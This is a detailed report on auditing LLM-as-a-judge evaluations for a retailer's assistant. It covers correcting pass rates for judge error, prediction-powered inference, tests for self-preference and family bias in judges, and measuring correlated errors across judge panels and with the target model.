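Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the observed pass rate. They simulated 1,000 verdicts and 200 human labels for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Ordinary intervals around the uncorrected pass rate almost never contained the true rate, while theirs did about 95% of the time.

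They say about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than ten points wide. However, their example is favourable because the judge's observed pass rate of 30% corrects to zero, and they cut off the part of the interval below zero. With the same judge and an observed rate of 70%, their formula gives an interval about 17 points wide. When the number of labels is fixed, they suggest labelling about ten good and ten bad answers first, then putting more of the remaining labels where the judge's errors add most to the uncertainty.

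### How dependence breaks the correction

Suppose two assistants both give good answers 60% of the time. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both, but it fails 80% of the unrelated assistant's bad answers and only 60% of the related assistant's. The retailer pools an equal number of bad answers from each and calculates a single specificity of 0.7.

| | Unrelated assistant | Related assistant | Gap |
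|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Observed pass rate | 62% | 70% | 8 points |
| Corrected with pooled specificity of 0.7 | 53% | 67% | 13 points |
| Corrected with separate specificities of 0.8 and 0.6 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

Using one pooled set of error rates to correct both assistants' scores makes the comparison worse. The formula divides the observed 8-point gap by 0.6, which widens it to about 13 points. If the judge had the same error rates for both assistants, its errors would have shrunk the true difference, and the division would restore it. Here the judge's errors created the whole gap.

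Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better, but it appeared 12.7 points worse in Mistral Large's raw verdicts and 33 points worse after those verdicts were corrected with pooled error rates. The 95% interval for the corrected estimate ran from 49 to 19 points worse, so it wrongly ruled out Gemma being the better model.

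The mistake arose because Mistral's J, measured against the human labels, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Mistral could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the confident mistake, but left an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. This happened even though Mistral comes from a different developer than either target, so an auditor should measure error rates for each target even when the register shows no family link.

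Fiedler recommends reporting the difference between the two J values with its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against pooling, but pooling can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero. On maths questions, for example, the interval included zero and the true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points, yet the pooled correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

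Error rates can also vary within one target's answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents a method that includes the error rates in the estimate and can treat different kinds of output separately. The retailer could correct its estimates for routine and disputed refunds separately, but each group would then need enough labels of its own.

### Combining many verdicts with few labels

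Prediction-powered inference corrects the average directly, without estimating the two error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and a few trusted measurements. For a pass rate, it works like this:

1. The judge grades a large number of conversations that nobody has labelled. Suppose it passes 70% of 5,000.
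2. Staff and the judge both grade a smaller random sample from the same population. Suppose staff pass 60% of 200 and the judge passes 70%.
3. The retailer subtracts the judge's average error on the small sample, 10 points, from its pass rate on the large one. The estimate is 60%.

This gives a correct estimate on average however bad the judge is, provided the labelled answers come from the same target and the same mix of conversations as the rest. The retailer also can't use labels it used to tune the judge's prompt, since the judge would make fewer errors on those than on new conversations.

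In practice, the two methods differ mainly on the first condition. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference gives wrong estimates if the share of good answers in the labelled sample differs from the share in the test, while the error-rate correction still works as long as the error rates haven't changed. But if the judge favours a new assistant, old labels don't help either method.

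A refined version, PPI++, also adjusts the weight given to the judge's verdicts. If the verdicts carry little information, the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ was the only method that showed Gemma clearly ahead, though its estimate of 14.9 points was about three times the true lead.

The methods also differ in precision. The next table compares them on the earlier example of two assistants that are both truly 60% good, with 200 staff labels and 5,000 further verdicts for each. All the methods use each assistant's own labels.

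| Method | Margin of error, unrelated assistant | Margin of error, related assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Staff labels alone | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±7.1 points | ±11.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.4 points | ±6.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.9 points | ±5.8 points |

For the related assistant, the error-rate correction gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone, and 5,000 judge verdicts improve the basic prediction-powered estimate by only 0.3 points. The judge's leniency towards that assistant makes its verdicts less informative, and statistical correction cannot recover the lost information.

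Lee and colleagues found a similar result for their correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. For each of seven judges, using the human labels to correct the judge's scores gave a less precise estimate than averaging the labels. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the judges that came closest to matching the precision of that average. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the correction gave a more precise estimate than human labels alone even with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, so whether it helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

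### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues worked out how many human labels any such method could save at most, given pass or fail verdicts, a random sample of human labels and an unlimited supply of judge verdicts. Under these conditions, no unbiased method can beat the optimally weighted form of prediction-powered inference, and the benefit depends only on the correlation r between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Each human label is worth at most 1 / (1 − r²) labels used without the judge.

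In the example above, r² is 0.50 for the unrelated assistant and 0.29 for the related one. The retailer's 200 labels could therefore give the precision of 400 labels for the first but only 280 for the second.

Their main result concerns targets at least as capable as the judge. If the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the target's true pass rate, then r² cannot exceed one half. Using the judge can then at most halve the number of labels needed, however many verdicts it gives.

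A judge that passes everything illustrates the condition. If an assistant gives good answers 90% of the time, that judge agrees with staff 90% of the time but provides no information. Now suppose a real judge grades 1,000 of the assistant's answers, wrongly failing 72 of the 900 good ones and wrongly passing 48 of the 100 bad ones. It agrees with staff 88% of the time, but it has made 120 mistakes to the assistant's 100. Even unlimited verdicts from this judge would make 200 human labels only about as informative as 240.

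A judge that grades answers by comparing them with its own can rank models in reverse order of accuracy, which is worse than failing to reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose several models answer a set of yes-or-no questions, and each gets right everything the judge gets right, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks each of these extra correct answers wrong, so the more accurate a model is, the lower it scores.

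In experiments with models from 2024, using a judge reduced the number of human labels needed by less than half in nearly every case. On the exam benchmark MMLU, the reduction exceeded half only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 came close to halving the number of labels for some of the models it graded but never cut it by more than half. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a firm verdict helped somewhat but did not change the result for the strongest models being graded.

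The models are now old, but the bound is a theorem and doesn't depend on them. Whether its condition holds can change, however. Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it, and a judge with access to the refund record may make far fewer mistakes than an assistant that had to handle the whole conversation. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the target, the limit rises from two to four. A company assessing a model stronger than any available judge has less reason to expect this advantage, and should budget for the same order of magnitude of human labels as it would need without a judge.

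### When the human labels are wrong

All these calculations treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling their disagreements. But people often disagree about open-ended work. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts assess models on business decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers.

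Even a low rate of labelling mistakes can make a good judge look bad. Suppose the judge is perfect and staff mislabel 5% of the 200 answers, marking 3 of the 60 bad answers as good and 7 of the 140 good answers as bad. Staff have then labelled 64 answers as bad, 57 correctly and 7 by mistake. The judge correctly passes those 7, but they count as false passes, so its measured false-pass rate is 7 out of 64, or 11%.

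Leaving out the disputed answers can make the judge look more accurate than it is, because those answers are often the hardest to judge. The retailer can calculate the judge's error rates separately against the first grader's labels, the second grader's labels and the settled labels. If the judge is more lenient towards the new assistant than towards the unrelated one in all three cases, the finding doesn't depend on whose labels are treated as correct. If the difference appears in only one, the retailer needs a clearer rubric before collecting more labels.

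Adding more graders won't expose a mistake that people and the judge share. If a confident tone leads both staff and the judge to pass a wrong answer, the labels will match the judge's verdict, and the measured false-pass rate will be too low. For claims that a record can settle, such as whether a refund went through or what the policy was that day, the retailer should take the label from the record.

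## Testing whether a judge favours its own model or family

Human labels can show that a judge is more lenient towards one assistant than another, but not why. The retailer's judge and new assistant share a developer, so the obvious suspicion is self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own or its family's outputs above equally good outputs from other models. The term describes a pattern in the scores and implies no motive. The cause still matters because removing names from the transcripts helps only if the judge responds to names, and adding a second judge helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

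A judge may also rank its own answers highly because they are better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions that doctors had submitted. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also ranked Opus first, so that figure alone is not evidence of bias. Qwen 3.5 122B placed its own answer above only 30.2% of competing answers, but the other judges ranked it even lower.

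The researchers therefore compared the rank each answer received from its own model with the average rank it received from the other seven. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus's 0.97 is close to the most it could have scored, because the other judges already placed its answers about second.

### Recognition, familiar wording and shared mistakes

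A judge may favour its own text because it recognises it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed this explanation in 2024 after finding that models better at identifying their own writing also favoured it more. In the same year, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri suggested that judges prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text they find easy to predict, which usually includes their own.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises both proposals and tries to separate them by removing each model's own wording. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The same models then scored the selections without labels. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. But the average advantage was only 0.003 points on a 7-point scale after the researchers accounted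 for selection quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings as one of two neighbouring scores.

Next, they labelled selections of similar quality as "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the other label, regardless of which model had made the selection. In a second test, on research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but lowered the feasibility score.

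Chae and colleagues take these results as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model's selections had a recognisable pattern that should have been familiar to it. But every model chose from the same sentences, which also removed the familiar wording that Wataoka and colleagues thought important, so the blind result fits their explanation too.

In Ansari and colleagues' medical test, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places, when the judges saw the name of the model behind each answer, so labels are not the main cause. The two studies may differ because a model's name doesn't explicitly label an answer as the judge's own, and a judge may not recognise its own product name. Whatever the reason, hiding authorship removes one possible influence but leaves most of the effect that Ansari and colleagues measured.

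Shared mistakes are a third explanation. Suppose the judge treats 30 days as the limit for returning a kettle, when the correct limit is 14. It will accept an answer that says 30 days, whoever wrote it. Since its own answers are especially likely to say 30 days, it will appear to favour itself even if it cannot recognise its own writing and does not favour its own style.

### Favouring a model trained on the judge's answers

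Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judges favour "students", small models trained on answers that the judge or a related model wrote. They distinguish three relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through further training or by learning from its outputs.
- They belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

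In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training so that the copies would not carry over traits from some other model. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained copies against each other on two benchmarks of open-ended questions.

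The preference leakage score measures how far a student's win rate depends on which teacher is judging. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons with Gemini's student, and Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in 40%. GPT-4o's 60% is 20% above the 50% average. The same calculation for Gemini's student gives 20%, so the score for the pair is 20%.

| Judge's relationship to the writer of the training answers | Preference leakage score |
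|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer had learned from the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias falls as the relationship becomes more distant, but all five figures come from Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the pair with the highest score of the three Mistral pairs. For students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was −0.1% when the students were Mistral models and 1.7% when they were Qwen models, even though each judge was also a teacher. The score also measures disagreement between two judges without establishing which is right. An auditor therefore can't correct a product's score by subtracting 23.6% or any other figure in the table.

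The bias score was 23.6% when student models learned to imitate a teacher's answers, but 5.2% when they learned from a teacher's choices between pairs of answers. The bias also grew with the share of teacher-written data, with no safe threshold. The retailer should therefore ask its supplier how much of the training data the judge wrote and how the supplier used that data.

Judges don't seem to show this bias because they recognise their own students' answers. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify those answers, they did about as well as random guessing. A small classifier trained for the task identified the right student out of three 82.4% of the time, so the answers contained traces of their teachers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for students of GPT and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for students of Llama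 and Gemini.

Paraphrasing is more useful for diagnosing this bias than for correcting it. In a separate test on comparisons with human labels, Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured models trained on its outputs than it wrongly favoured their rivals. The gap changed little with paraphrasing, from 17.8 points to 18.7, but calibrating the verdicts on a held-out set reduced it to 7.3.

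### Subtracting the mistakes a judge would make anyway

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that many earlier studies mistook judges' ordinary errors for favouritism. A judge that couldn't answer a question is also likely to have difficulty comparing answers to it, so some of its votes for its own wrong answer result from that difficulty.

The evaluator quality baseline estimates how strongly a judge favours a worse answer that it didn't write. Researchers took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's, and recorded how strongly the judge favoured its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and had the judge compare again. The difference between the two results is the extra support the judge gives its own answer.

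Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answer on 30% of such questions and for another model's wrong answer on 26%. Only the 4-point difference is evidence of self-preference, and it may be due to chance. If each percentage came from a separate set of 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 10 points. Using the same questions for both, as Roytburg and colleagues did, usually narrows the interval.

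When the baseline was applied to reproductions of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 queries, only 51% of the initial findings remained statistically significant. The measured bias fell by 89.6% on average, but this average counts a result that dropped below zero as a reduction of more than 100%, so it doesn't mean every judge kept about a tenth of its bias. On the MMLU exam, Llama 3.3 70B's figure fell from 65.4% to 23.3 points, which is still large. Among the Qwen 2.5 models on the same exam, the remaining bias rose with size, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest.

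The baseline also reversed the result on the news-summary task that Panickssery and colleagues had used. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than for other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5.2 labelled which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on another judge model.

The comparison has weaknesses. Two wrong answers to the same question may not be equally persuasive, although the judges and the models they were compared with had similar success rates overall. If the other model belongs to the judge's family, the subtraction also removes any preference the judge has for that family. Some results are based on small samples, with as few as 20 questions in one maths test, and the judges were mostly models from 2024.

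An auditor needs both numbers from the worked example. The 4 points measure how much the judge favours itself, and the 30% measures how often it votes for its own wrong answers. If the retailer's assistant makes the same mistakes as the judge, its score will be too high even if the judge would accept those mistakes from any model. Giving the judge the correct refund policy would fix this, whereas hiding the assistant's name would have no effect.

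### Separating family preference from quality

The retailer's judge and assistant are different models from the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of relationship with four open-weight families, and no judge graded its own answers. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total.

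In the table below, "support" is a family's average share of the vote in its comparisons, so 50% is an even split. The uncorrected difference is between the support a judge gave its own family and the support it gave the other families. The corrected difference is between the support a family received from its own judge and the support it received from the other three judges.

| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's average support for other families | Uncorrected difference | Support from the other three judges | Corrected difference |
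|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 46.0% | 16.0 points | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 48.6% | 5.7 points | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 48.6% | 5.8 points | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 50.1% | −0.4 points | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

(Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

After correction, the Qwen and Yi judges both favoured their own family by 7.6 points, although in the uncorrected figures the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge looks fair. Qwen's answers were the strongest, so some of its judge's preference for them was deserved, while Yi's were the weakest, which hid its judge's bias. The corrected figure is a judge-by-target interaction, meaning the extra support a particular judge gives a particular target after removing the judge's general leniency and the target's general quality.

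The average corrected difference was 6.7 points. This probably understates the effect, because 55.4% of verdicts named a different winner when the answers swapped positions, and the researchers counted those cases as ties. To check whether differences in answer quality explained the result, they also examined 248 comparisons on which two human graders agreed. Accounting for the human verdicts barely changed the estimate of family preference.

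This study also gives some support to the familiarity explanation. On average, the judges assigned tokens in same-family answers about twice the probability they assigned tokens in other families' answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. The reduction doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, since good writing might be both easier to predict and more deserving of a vote.

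Other tests have produced mixed results. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports self-preference in every judge it tested that handles both images and text, and a positive preference in 9 of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges passing their own family's answers more often. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also agreed least with human graders.

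### An audit that found no family preference

The most informative null result comes from *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers and had 12 AI reviewers look for them. Judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then decided whether each review had found each error. Eight of the reviewers each ran on a model from just one of these companies, so the researchers could compare the same-family judge with the other two on the same reviews.

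The same-family judge credited 1.37 percentage points fewer detections on astrophysics papers and 0.17 points fewer on machine-learning papers, whereas self-preference would have led it to credit more. The 95% intervals for these differences were −2.4 to −0.4 and −1.0 to 0.7 points, so any average inflation was probably under one point. Adjusting for how readily each judge gives credit overall barely changed the results.

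The researchers also looked at cases where one judge credited a reviewer with detecting an error and the other two said the reviewer had missed it. If family made no difference, that judge would be from the reviewer's own family about a third of the time, and self-preference would raise that share. The shares were lower, at 16.9% for astrophysics and 24.3% for machine learning.

Each of these judges knew which error the researchers had planted and only had to check whether the review mentioned it. Their verdicts correlated at 0.90 or above, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.58 when the judges had to decide, without an answer key, whether a reviewer's complaint about an unaltered paper was justified. Zubeldia and colleagues didn't test for family preference on this harder task, and the test they did run couldn't detect a preference that all three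 judges shared.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines a task between these extremes. An official judge had checked 30 research reports written by AI agents for integrity, and Claude Opus 5.5 regraded them with the same rubric. Claude passed 12 reports and the official judge passed 6. Both judges failed OpenAI's agents on the fewest criteria and open-weight agents on the most.

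Claude was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own developer. Its failure rate for them was 8.6 percentage points lower than the official judge's, compared with 2.2 points lower for OpenAI's agents and 3.8 for the open-weight agents. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish family preference. The official judge had failed OpenAI's agents on only 3.5% of criteria, so their rate could fall by at most 3.5 points. Claude cut that rate by a larger proportion than it cut the rate for Anthropic's agents. Claude also ran in different software from the official judge, with different access to files, so even a significant difference couldn't have been attributed to the model alone.

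### Checkable answers and matters of taste

Judges are safe from self-preference on questions with a correct answer only if they can check that answer. Li and colleagues found the least preference leakage on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and more on writing and programming. But Roytburg and colleagues still found strong self-preference on MMLU, where every question has a correct answer. Their judges had to choose between answers without seeing the key, while Zubeldia and colleagues' judges could consult a record of the error.

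The retailer can therefore reduce the opportunity for self-preference by giving the judge the refund record and the policy in force that day. The judge may still misread them, but it no longer has to rely on a belief it may share with the assistant.

No such record exists for kindness or clarity. If the judge prefers the new assistant's short sentences, that could reflect a habit of its model family or good judgement, and another judge's disagreement doesn't show which. Ansari and colleagues faced this problem in medicine. They measured how differently a model and its rivals rank the same answer, but had not completed the physician review that could show whose ranking was better. For the retailer, customers' preferences are what matter, so it needs blind ratings from customers or experienced staff. A written rubric can't replace those ratings, since self-preference in the medical test was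 almost the same with a rubric (1.22 places) as without one (1.26).

### A test protocol

The retailer can test for family preference with the answers it has already collected for measuring error rates, plus two more judges.

1. **Hide authorship.** Remove model names, product names and signatures from everything the judge reads, including phrases such as "your previous answer". Leave the rest of the wording alone in the main test.
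2. **Match the answers on quality.** Using the staff's blind grades, the retailer compares bad answers with equally bad ones and good with equally good. It shouldn't match on the judge's own scores, because the bias under test would affect the matching.
3. **Have every judge grade every assistant.** The two extra judges should come from developers unrelated to either assistant. If the judges compare pairs, they should see each pair in both orders.
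4. **Estimate the judge-by-target interaction.** Subtract the outside judges' result from the current judge's result for each assistant, then subtract one difference from the other.
5. **Compare the verdicts with the human labels.** The interaction shows that the judges treat the assistants differently, and the labels show whose verdicts are better.

In the earlier example, two assistants each gave 60% good answers. The current judge passed 40% of the related assistant's bad answers and 20% of the unrelated assistant's. Suppose the outside judges pass, on average, 25% and 15%, respectively.

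| | Current judge passes | Outside judges pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related assistant's bad answers | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Unrelated assistant's bad answers | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| Interaction | | | 10 points |

The current judge is 20 points more lenient towards the related assistant, but that assistant's bad answers are also harder for the outside judges to catch, by 10 points. The remaining 10 points may be family preference. The retailer should repeat the calculation for good answers, since a judge can also favour an assistant by wrongly failing fewer of its good answers.

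With 200 labelled answers per assistant, 80 of them bad, the margin of error on the interaction could be as wide as ±19 points. Reducing it to ±10 could take 275 bad answers per assistant, which means labelling almost 700 answers from each. The margin will usually be smaller, because judges grading the same answers tend to make some of the same errors, but a small test is still unlikely to show whether a judge favours its own model or family.

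If the retailer finds an interaction, it can look for the cause with two follow-up tests. It can rewrite the answers in a neutral style, have staff confirm that the quality hasn't changed, and grade them again. It can also run the evaluator quality baseline on questions that the judge gets wrong.

| Result | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| Interaction near zero with a narrow interval | Keeping the judge for these assistants and this task, provided its error rates against human labels are acceptable |
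| Interaction near zero with a wide interval | No conclusion; the shared developer remains a risk indicator |
| Positive interaction, and the labels support the outside judges | Replacing the judge, or correcting each assistant's score with its own error rates |
| Positive interaction, and the labels support the current judge | Keeping the judge, since the outside judges are missing real quality |
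| The interaction shrinks after neutral rewriting | Treating style as a likely cause, and choosing a judge from another family for questions of tone |
| The judge accepts its own and other models' wrong answers equally often | Giving it the policy and refund record, or using a judge that knows the subject better |
| All judges are more lenient than staff towards the same assistant | Relying on human labels, because adding similar judges would repeat the error |

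The retailer should decide before the test how large an interaction must be to matter. If 40% of an assistant's answers are bad and the judge passes an extra 10% of them, the assistant's pass rate rises by 4 points. That would change the decision for an assistant that scores 90% against a threshold of 88%, but not for one that scores 95%.

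## Measuring errors that judges share with each other and with the target

The retailer now has three judges, one from the assistant's developer and two from other developers, and could let them vote. Suppose each judge passes 20% of the assistant's bad answers. If their mistakes are independent, all three pass the same bad answer only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If their mistakes are identical, they do so 20% of the time and the two extra judges add nothing. A unanimous pass doesn't show which case applies, so the retailer has to measure how often the judges err together.

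### Why votes need independent errors

The argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, each voter is right more than half the time, and the voters err independently. The majority's accuracy then rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%. If each judge is right 80% of the time, a majority vote would be right 89.6% of the time with three judges and 98.0% with nine.

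Judges' errors are independent when one judge's mistake on an answer doesn't make another judge's mistake more likely. Language models' errors may not be independent, because the models learn from much of the same text and some answers are hard for all of them to grade.

The effective number of judges expresses the loss as a single figure. It uses a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 for survey samples. Score each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and suppose these scores have the same variance v for every judge and the same correlation c between every pair. The average of k judges' scores then has this variance:

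variance of the average = v × (1 + (k − 1) × c) / k

If the judges were independent, c would be 0 and the average of n judges would have a variance of v / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

Correlations vary between pairs of judges, so in practice c is the mean across all pairs. With a mean of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges, and three are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391), or 1.68. Adding more judges can't raise the effective number above 1 / c, which is about 2.6 here.

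The retailer can calculate the correlation between two judges' errors from its 200 labelled answers. Suppose each judge gives 20 wrong verdicts, and both are wrong on 10 of the same answers. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 2. The correlation is the excess rate of joint errors divided by the largest possible excess, (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.10 − 0.01), or 0.44. Three judges with that correlation between every pair are equivalent to about 1.6 independent judges.

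### Nine judges worth about two

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was natural language inference, in which the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

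Kohli also simulated how the panel would have performed if its judges' errors had been independent. Kohli estimated each judge's error rates separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, then used those rates to draw the nine votes independently. The Condorcet gap is the amount by which the real panel fell short of this prediction. Kohli repeated the test on two more inference datasets and on RewardBench's pairs of answers.

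| Dataset | Effective number | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges | Condorcet gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main task) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 22.0 points |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 14.0 points |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 7.6 points |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 6.8 points |

On the main task, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous labels were correct 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for split votes. A unanimous vote is therefore evidence that the label is correct, but weaker evidence than it would be if the judges erred independently.

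Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each family was worth 1.93. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also concludes that mixing families doesn't restore independent errors when the judges share a prompt.

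More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and tried the Dawid–Skene method, which infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset. On the main task, accuracy weighting raised the result only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel less accurate on AlphaNLI.

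Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the main gap to shared difficulty. That share may be too low, because the simulation measures difficulty by how much people disagree, which misses items that are easy for people but hard for models. The cause matters little for the retailer, since the judges fail together either way.

The comparable effective number for people is 4.0 to 5.8, about twice the judges' figure. Kohli estimated it by drawing ten labels per item from the pool of 100, as if the people were interchangeable. This method can't detect a misunderstanding that particular people repeat across items. The correct answer is also defined as the majority label from the same pool. A real panel of ten people may therefore have a lower effective number.

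### Does the result carry over to judging?

Language inference is an imperfect proxy for grading because the judge picks one of two or three labels instead of applying a rubric to a conversation, and many items have no clear answer. On the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity explains only part of the result, because the effective number was still just 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

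A larger panel of newer models did no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models from ten providers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same three inference tasks. They were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 judges by Kohli's formula. A different panel of 32 models, which labelled online comments as toxic or non-toxic, was worth 1.68 judges.

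These figures depend on what the auditor wants from the panel. When the researchers instead measured how closely the inference panel's split of votes matched the split among people, the panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 human labels. An auditor who reports an effective number should therefore state whether it describes right-or-wrong verdicts or the spread of opinion.

The evidence closest to the retailer's task comes from Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They sampled 5,003 pairs of an answer and a rubric criterion from seven benchmarks with human judgments. Three language models graded the pairs, and so did Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no explanation. Despite the difference in design, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time on the errors Jev was most confident about, compared with the 50% expected if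 the errors were independent.

Some of those shared errors may be differences in convention. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, Jev and all three language models scored the answers lower than people had, which could happen if the human raters followed a habit that the rubric didn't mention. A clearer rubric might fix such errors, but another judge wouldn't.

### Testing the judge against the target

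Even with a single judge, errors matter if the target shares them. Kuai and colleagues check for this dependence before the judge grades anything. They give the judge, the target and a group of other models the same multiple-choice questions, then compare the models' mistakes in two steps.

The audit first counts the questions that both the judge and the target get wrong. Two unrelated models will often fail the same hard question, so the audit measures each question's difficulty by the share of other models that fail it, then estimates the judge's and the target's chances of failing at each level of difficulty. Multiplying the two chances gives the rate of joint failures expected from unrelated models. The audit subtracts this from the actual rate and gives more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is less likely to happen by chance.

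Suppose the retailer writes 300 multiple-choice questions about its refund policy and gets these results:

| Questions | Other models wrong | Judge wrong | Assistant wrong | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong in fact | Excess | Weight | Weighted excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 10% | 10 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 100 medium | 40% | 30 | 40 | 12 | 16 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
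| 100 hard | 80% | 70 | 80 | 56 | 58 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| All 300 | | 110 | 130 | 69 | 80 | 11 | | 7.3 |

The weight is the share of other models that answered correctly. Dividing the weighted excess by 300 gives an index of 0.024. Without adjusting for difficulty, the retailer would have expected 48 joint failures (110 × 130 / 300) and found an excess of 32 instead of 11.

To test whether chance could explain the result, a program simulates thousands of runs in which the judge and the assistant fail independently at the rates in the table. The weighted excess in these runs would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. A value of 7.3 would therefore be rare, and the six joint failures on easy questions would be worth examining.

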